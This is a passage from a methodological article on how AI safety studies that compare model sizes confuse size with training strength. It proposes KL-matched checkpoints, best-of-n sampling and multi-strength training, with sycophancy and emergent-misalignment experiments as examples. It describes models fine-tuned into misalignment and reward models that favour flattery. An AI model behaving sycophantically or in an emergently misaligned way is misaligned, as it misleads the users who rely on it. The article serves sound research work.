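Ji and colleagues saw the same pattern without varying model size, when they compared checkpoints of one model, TinyLlama, after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. This supports their theory, but Springer and colleagues found that longer pretraining also makes a model more sensitive to a given update, so training strength may have varied across these checkpoints too.

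In experiments with two stages of training, unequal training strength can distort the size trend at both stages, because the second starts from models that the first may have changed by different amounts. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) fine-tunes three sizes of GPT-4.1 to be misaligned and then tries to realign them. The results suggest that both susceptibility to misalignment and the success of realignment depend on size. When the smallest model had been misaligned by training on code, it was even more harmful after realignment. A small model might be harder to realign, or the realignment data might have moved it less or in a different direction.

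### When the same recipe is the right comparison

A same-recipe design correctly shows what happens when a developer scales up a model and changes nothing else. The result reflects every effect of the larger size, including any change in training strength. In the first example, a developer who replaces the small model with the large one will see sycophancy fall from 40% to 30%, and the reason may not matter to users.

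Some risks do involve the same settings across model sizes, since a company that fine-tunes a model through a commercial service may well leave the settings at their defaults. Bowen and colleagues point out that none of the threats they study requires a particular training method, and that LoRA is common in practice. If larger models learn more harmful behavior from the same contaminated dataset, fine-tuning them on it is more dangerous, even if they also learn harmless material faster.

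There is also a good argument against always equalising strength. If larger models learn more from each example because they are larger, that is an effect of size, and equalising strength may remove what the researcher wants to study. The same applies to Eshuijs and colleagues' models. A model that rarely writes harmful replies gets little reinforcement for them, and this is arguably how its safety training protects it.

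It is a mistake to treat a trend found under one fixed recipe as a property of model size, because developers often change other settings when they scale up. OpenAI searched for a separate learning rate for each InstructGPT model, and Meta halved the KL coefficient for its larger Llama 2 models. The trend may not describe models trained with such adjustments.

Extrapolation can fail even if the recipe never changes. In the example, √KL fell from 2 to 1 as the model grew tenfold. If it fell by another 1 with the next tenfold increase, it would reach zero, and the sycophancy rate would be 20%. The rate could not fall further, because a model that training doesn't change stays at its starting rate. Extending the line through 40% and 30% would give 10% for a model a thousand times the size of the first, instead of the correct 20%.

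The two interpretations also call for different precautions. If larger models become misaligned mainly because they train faster, a lower learning rate or an earlier stop should prevent much of the harm, as the lower rate did for GPT-4o. If they are more susceptible at any given training strength, weaker training would help less, and developers would need to change the data or test large models more thoroughly. A decline with size can be just as misleading. The developer in the example might conclude that large models resist sycophancy and train the large one for longer to improve its other abilities, but at 4 nats it would be as sycophantic as the small model.

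## Experimental designs that separate size from training strength

A same-recipe design uses the same written settings for every model size but lets training strength differ. Researchers can instead tune the settings for each size, hold some measure of training strength equal, or train every size at several strengths. Each option removes only some of the differences between small and large models.

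### Tuning the settings at each size

Researchers can tune settings such as learning rate and batch size separately for each model size, usually by validation loss, and then compare the best runs. This prevents a model from looking worse merely because its settings suited a different size.

Pretraining research has a well-documented example of the effects of untuned settings. Kaplan and colleagues in 2020 and Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022 both estimated how the best model size N grows with training compute C, using the form N ∝ C^a. Kaplan's team estimated a at 0.88, and Hoffmann's team estimated it at 0.5. With 100 times as much compute, the best model would be 58 times larger under the first estimate and 10 times larger under the second.

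*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reproduced the 2020 result with models of 5 to 901 million parameters, then made a series of corrections on two datasets.

| Correction, in order | Exponent a on RefinedWeb | Exponent a on OpenWebText2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (reproduction of the 2020 law) | 0.835 | 0.864 |
| Count the compute used by the last layer | 0.706 | 0.699 |
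| Shorten the learning-rate warm-up for small models | 0.602 | 0.603 |
| Tune the learning rate, batch size and one Adam setting for each size | 0.497 | 0.518 |

Tuning accounts for 0.105 of the exponent's total fall of 0.338 on RefinedWeb, or 31%, and for 25% of its fall on OpenWebText2. The share depends a little on the order of the corrections. When Porian and colleagues tuned the settings but left the other two problems in place, the exponent on RefinedWeb fell to 0.717, a decrease equal to 35% of the total fall.

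The warm-up problem also came from using the same setting at every size. The 2020 recipe raised the learning rate gradually over about 1.6 billion tokens, and some small models reached their best stopping point before the warm-up ended. Settings that were not adjusted for model size, including warm-up, explain 62% of the fall on RefinedWeb and 52% on OpenWebText2.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, put more weight on how the 2020 study counted parameters. That study left out the embedding layers, which make up a larger share of the parameters in small models. But Pearce and Song used 0.73 as the 2020 exponent, which Kaplan's team had already adjusted for batch size, so less of the discrepancy remained for tuning to explain.

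The shared settings mainly harmed small models. With a fixed batch of about 524,000 tokens, the best small models trained for only a few hundred steps. Tuning lowered the loss by up to 0.5 nats per token at the lowest compute budgets and made little difference at the highest.

The search for settings used about 1.3 times as much compute as one of the scaling experiments it was meant to support. Porian and colleagues estimate that they could have found similar settings using only models of up to 57 million parameters, with about 9% of the compute of one experiment. O'Neill and colleagues used a similar shortcut in post-training, applying the defaults from their sweep to models with 80 and 235 billion parameters without a new search. On the 80-billion-parameter model, they first ran full fine-tuning at 2.6 times the learning rate their rule recommends. After they corrected the rate, the loss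 came within 0.003 nats of LoRA's.

Tuning the learning rate alone does not equalise training strength, and neither does tuning all the settings. Comparing tuned models therefore shows how sycophantic well-trained models of each size are, but not whether size or training strength explains the difference.

### Comparing checkpoints at equal KL divergence

To compare models that have moved equally far from their starting points, a researcher can save checkpoints throughout each run and estimate each checkpoint's KL divergence from its starting model on a shared set of prompts. The researcher then tests the behaviour at checkpoints with the same divergence.

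The table compares the two models whose sycophancy starts at 20% and rises by 10 points per unit of √KL. The same recipe moves the small model 4 nats and the large one 1 nat. Each entry is the large model's sycophancy rate minus the small model's, in percentage points, under one of three possible effects of size.

| True effect of size | Same recipe | Both at 1 nat | Both at 4 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
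| None | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Large model is 10 points higher at any strength | 0 | +10 | +10 |
| Large model gains 15 points per unit of √KL, not 10 | −5 | +5 | +10 |

Comparing models at equal KL divergence recovers the true effect in the first two rows. In the third row, the effect depends on training strength, so a researcher who tested only at 1 nat would see half the difference that exists at 4 nats.

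Comparing the models at 1 nat requires no extra training, because the small model passed 1 nat on its way to 4. The researcher only has to draw samples to estimate KL divergence and test the behaviour. Comparing them at 4 nats requires training the large model for about twice as many steps, if its divergence grows with the square of the number of steps.

Checkpoints at the same divergence may also come from different stages of training. The small model would reach 1 nat about halfway through its run, when a decaying learning rate is still fairly high, while the large model would reach it at the end. A constant learning rate avoids this mismatch.

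Gao and colleagues raise two objections to KL divergence as a measure, and both apply here. The first is that divergence grows at different rates under different methods. This matters less when every size trains with the same algorithm, because Gao and colleagues still found clean trends within a single method. The second is that some changes add divergence without affecting the reward, which could distort any comparison between sizes.

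A reply can be split into the answer it gives and the wording it uses. The total KL divergence is the divergence of the answers plus the average divergence of the wording for a given answer. Suppose two models both start with 20% false confirmations on the Sydney prompt and both move 0.5 nats. If the first moves 0.1 nats in its answers and 0.4 in its wording, it ends with about 40% false confirmations, while the second ends with 60% if it moves 0.38 nats in its answers and 0.12 in its wording.

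Measuring only the answer's share would prevent the test from ever finding an effect of size. If there are two possible answers and two models start at the same sycophancy rate, equal shifts towards agreement must leave them at the same rate.

Unequal starting rates also complicate the comparison, because the same divergence can produce different changes in percentage points. A divergence of 0.22 nats in the answers raises the rate of false confirmations from 20% to 50% in one model, but only from 5% to about 25% in another.

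Most of the evidence on how well KL divergence tracks side effects concerns forgetting. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image classifier. It still explained 93% when the trained model came first in the divergence. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%, and changes in the network's internal activations explained 52% to 55%.

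The fit was looser in language models, where KL divergence explained 71% of the variation. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting across models, methods and datasets, or about 27% of the variation. That study estimated KL from 100 examples, so some of the scatter may be measurement noise. KL divergence looks like a better measure than weight change, but models with the same KL divergence can still have quite different side effects.

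### Comparing at equal reward gain or task score

Researchers can instead compare checkpoints that have gained the same amount of reward or reached the same score on the training task. Most runs already log these numbers, so the comparison takes little extra work.

Gao and colleagues give some support for using the reward model's own score, because reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling looked much more alike when plotted against that score than against KL divergence. The two methods still differed in that reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the two reward models' scores and later reached a higher peak in gold reward.

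Two models can gain the same reward but change by different amounts during training. Aouad and colleagues derived a limit on reward gain for a given KL divergence. At that limit, a model with half the spread of rewards needs four times the divergence for the same gain.

Matching on the final score is riskier, because a model that starts with a higher score needs less training to reach it. Suppose the reward rises by 0.5 points per unit of √KL in both models from the earlier example, but the large model starts 0.5 points ahead. To reach 1 point above the small model's starting score, the small model moves 4 nats and the large model moves 1 nat. If size has no effect, their sycophancy rates are 40% and 30%, so matching on reward produces the same false decline as the shared recipe.

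This problem can arise whenever a researcher matches models on an outcome of training. A model's final score depends on both its starting score and the effect of training, so among models with the same final score, those that started higher received less training. Any side effect that grows with training then looks weaker in those models. Larger policies often start higher, as they did in Bai and colleagues' experiments, so the error tends to make large models look safer when training increases the harm.

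KL divergence is also an outcome of training, so matching models on it can remove part of the effect of size. But every model starts at a KL divergence of zero, so none has a head start.

Comparing runs at matched accuracy is less hazardous when they all start from the same model. Shenfeld and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning at similar final accuracy on a new task. The similarity of internal representations to those of the starting model was 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.94 after reinforcement learning, where 1 means identical. This comparison is informative because neither method had a head start, which is rarely true of models of different sizes.

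Task scores can also stop rising before side effects do. In Schreiber and Goldstein's two GPT-4o runs, the lower learning rate cut the gap in alignment by about three-quarters, yet a researcher matching runs on task performance would have treated the two as nearly equal.

Other training statistics may be even worse. Under DPO, Rafailov and colleagues found little or no relation between how well a model ranked preference pairs and how often judges preferred its summaries. Under IPO, they found a weak positive relation, but it came entirely from differences between model sizes and disappeared within any one size.

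### Best-of-n sampling

One design involves no training. The researcher draws n replies to each prompt from every starting model, scores them with one reward model and keeps the highest-scoring reply. The selected replies behave like samples from a new policy whose KL divergence from the starting model depends mainly on n.

To derive the formula, rank all the replies a model could write by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single random reply is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale, whereas the best of n falls at position u with density n·u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of that density over the selected replies gives

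KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16, this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats. Neither the model's size nor the reward model appears in the formula, so n = 16 seems to apply the same amount of selection to every model.

The formula assumes that the same reply almost never comes up twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula gives only an upper bound. If no single reply has a probability above δ, the true value is at most 2n(n − 1)δ lower. With n = 16 and δ = 0.0001, which is plausible for long replies, the error is under 0.05 nats.

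For short answers, the error can be large and vary between models. Suppose again that only two replies to the Sydney prompt are possible and the reward model wrongly prefers the false confirmation. With n = 16, selection raises the rate of false confirmation from 20% to 97% for a small model and from 5% to 56% for a large one. Their true divergences are 1.44 and 1.01 nats, while the formula gives 1.84 for both. Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator based on how probable each selected reply was under the starting model. In this example, it averages 1.46 nats for the small model and 1.04 for the large one.

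Even where the formula is accurate, equal KL divergence gives unequal reward gains. If scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best of 16 replies scores on average 1.77σ above the mean. A model with σ = 1 therefore gains 1.77 points, while one with σ = 0.5 gains 0.88.

The main limitation of best-of-n is that it changes no weights. It only selects among replies the starting model already gives, so it could reveal whether a reward model favours flattery more when it scores large models' replies, but not how training on one task affects answers to unrelated questions, as in emergent misalignment. A researcher could fine-tune each model on its selected replies, but that would bring back the problem of unequal training strength.

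Best-of-n requires n times the usual sampling, which is modest at n = 16 but grows quickly with strength. Gao and colleagues needed 60,000 replies per prompt to reach about 10 nats. Best-of-n is therefore practical only for small divergences. Because reinforcement learning uses KL so differently, best-of-n results at 1.84 nats also don't predict what a training run would do at the same divergence.

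### Training each size at several strengths

A researcher can also train each model size several times, varying the number of steps or the learning rate, and plot the behaviour against the measured KL divergence. This shows how the effect of size changes with training strength.

If size had no true effect in the two-model example, every run from both models would fall on the line 20 + 10√KL, and the apparent decline would disappear. If the large model instead gained 15 points per unit of √KL, both lines would start at 20% and then diverge. The researcher would see that size makes no difference before training but matters more as KL increases. A comparison at a single KL value cannot show this pattern.

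Shenfeld and colleagues tested an existing claim that larger models forget less. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on science questions, using many combinations of learning rate, batch size, schedule and number of epochs. For each size, they plotted accuracy on the new task against performance on older ones and drew a curve through the best trade-offs.

The larger models started with better general abilities, but high accuracy on the new task came with substantial forgetting at every size. Training all the models with a single recipe could easily have produced an apparent size trend, because they might have stopped at different points on similar trade-off curves. But the experiment covers only one task and less than a fivefold range of sizes, and it keeps only runs close to the best trade-off, which can favour lucky ones.

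Another precedent comes from Rafailov and colleagues, who trained Pythia models of three sizes in 63 configurations. They evaluated four intermediate checkpoints within the training epoch as well as the final models, so readers can compare win rates across sizes at similar divergences.

Emergent misalignment would be a good candidate for this design. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a 2025 study by Chua and colleagues in which training on medical data caused misalignment of about 42% in Qwen3-32B but 0 to 9% in the 8-billion-parameter model. They consider this consistent with the effect requiring a minimum model size. If that is right, the smaller model's curve should stay near zero at every training strength, whereas it should rise at higher strengths if the model merely needs more training.

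Whole curves are easiest to interpret if it does not matter which setting the researcher varies. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) provides some evidence that it does not matter. In models trained on harmful data, including a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, misalignment generally rose as the loss on that kind of data fell, and changing the learning schedule made little difference. In some runs, though, the loss dropped quickly and then levelled off, which would leave few distinct training strengths to compare.

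A run with no preference training is also a useful control. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) derives how a model should change as preference training gets stronger, and includes a zero-strength run that goes through the same pipeline. Any change in that run must come from the rest of the pipeline. The study also reports where its models ended up, since real training might not follow the theoretical curve.

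Testing every strength at every size takes one training run per combination, preferably repeated with more than one random seed. The largest model uses most of the compute. With four sizes, each three times the last and trained on the same data, its share is about two-thirds, so a researcher can save a lot of compute by testing fewer strengths at that size.

Using several checkpoints from one run as different training strengths takes even less compute. In Porian and colleagues' pretraining experiments, using single runs with a constant learning rate to cover several training lengths took about half the compute of separate runs with a decaying rate for each length. However, the constant rate gave a worse final loss, so the models were less like those a developer would release.

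This design still depends on how training strength is measured. If more of the KL divergence in models of one size comes from changes in wording, their curve will look flatter even if training affects their answers just as strongly. The curves also need to cover overlapping ranges of KL divergence. If one size covers 1 to 3 nats and another 5 to 30, comparing them requires extrapolation.

### What a multi-size study should report

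Researchers who can't afford a new design can still give readers the means to check for unequal strength. For each model size, a study should report:

- the behaviour and the reward or task score of the starting model, measured on the same tests as the trained model;
- the KL divergence at each tested checkpoint, including which model comes first, which prompts the researchers used, whether the figure is per token or per reply, and the average reply length;
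- the behaviour and score at several checkpoints, including some early ones;
- the spread of rewards across the starting model's replies to the same prompt, if training used a reward;
- every setting that changed with size, including learning rates set by a rule, and the variation between random seeds.

Early checkpoints are especially useful. In the two-model example, final sycophancy is 40% in the small model and 30% in the large one. Reporting their KL divergences, 4 and 1 nats respectively, would reveal that the comparison is uneven. Adding an earlier checkpoint of the small model, with 30% sycophancy at 1 nat, would show that the difference disappears at equal divergence.
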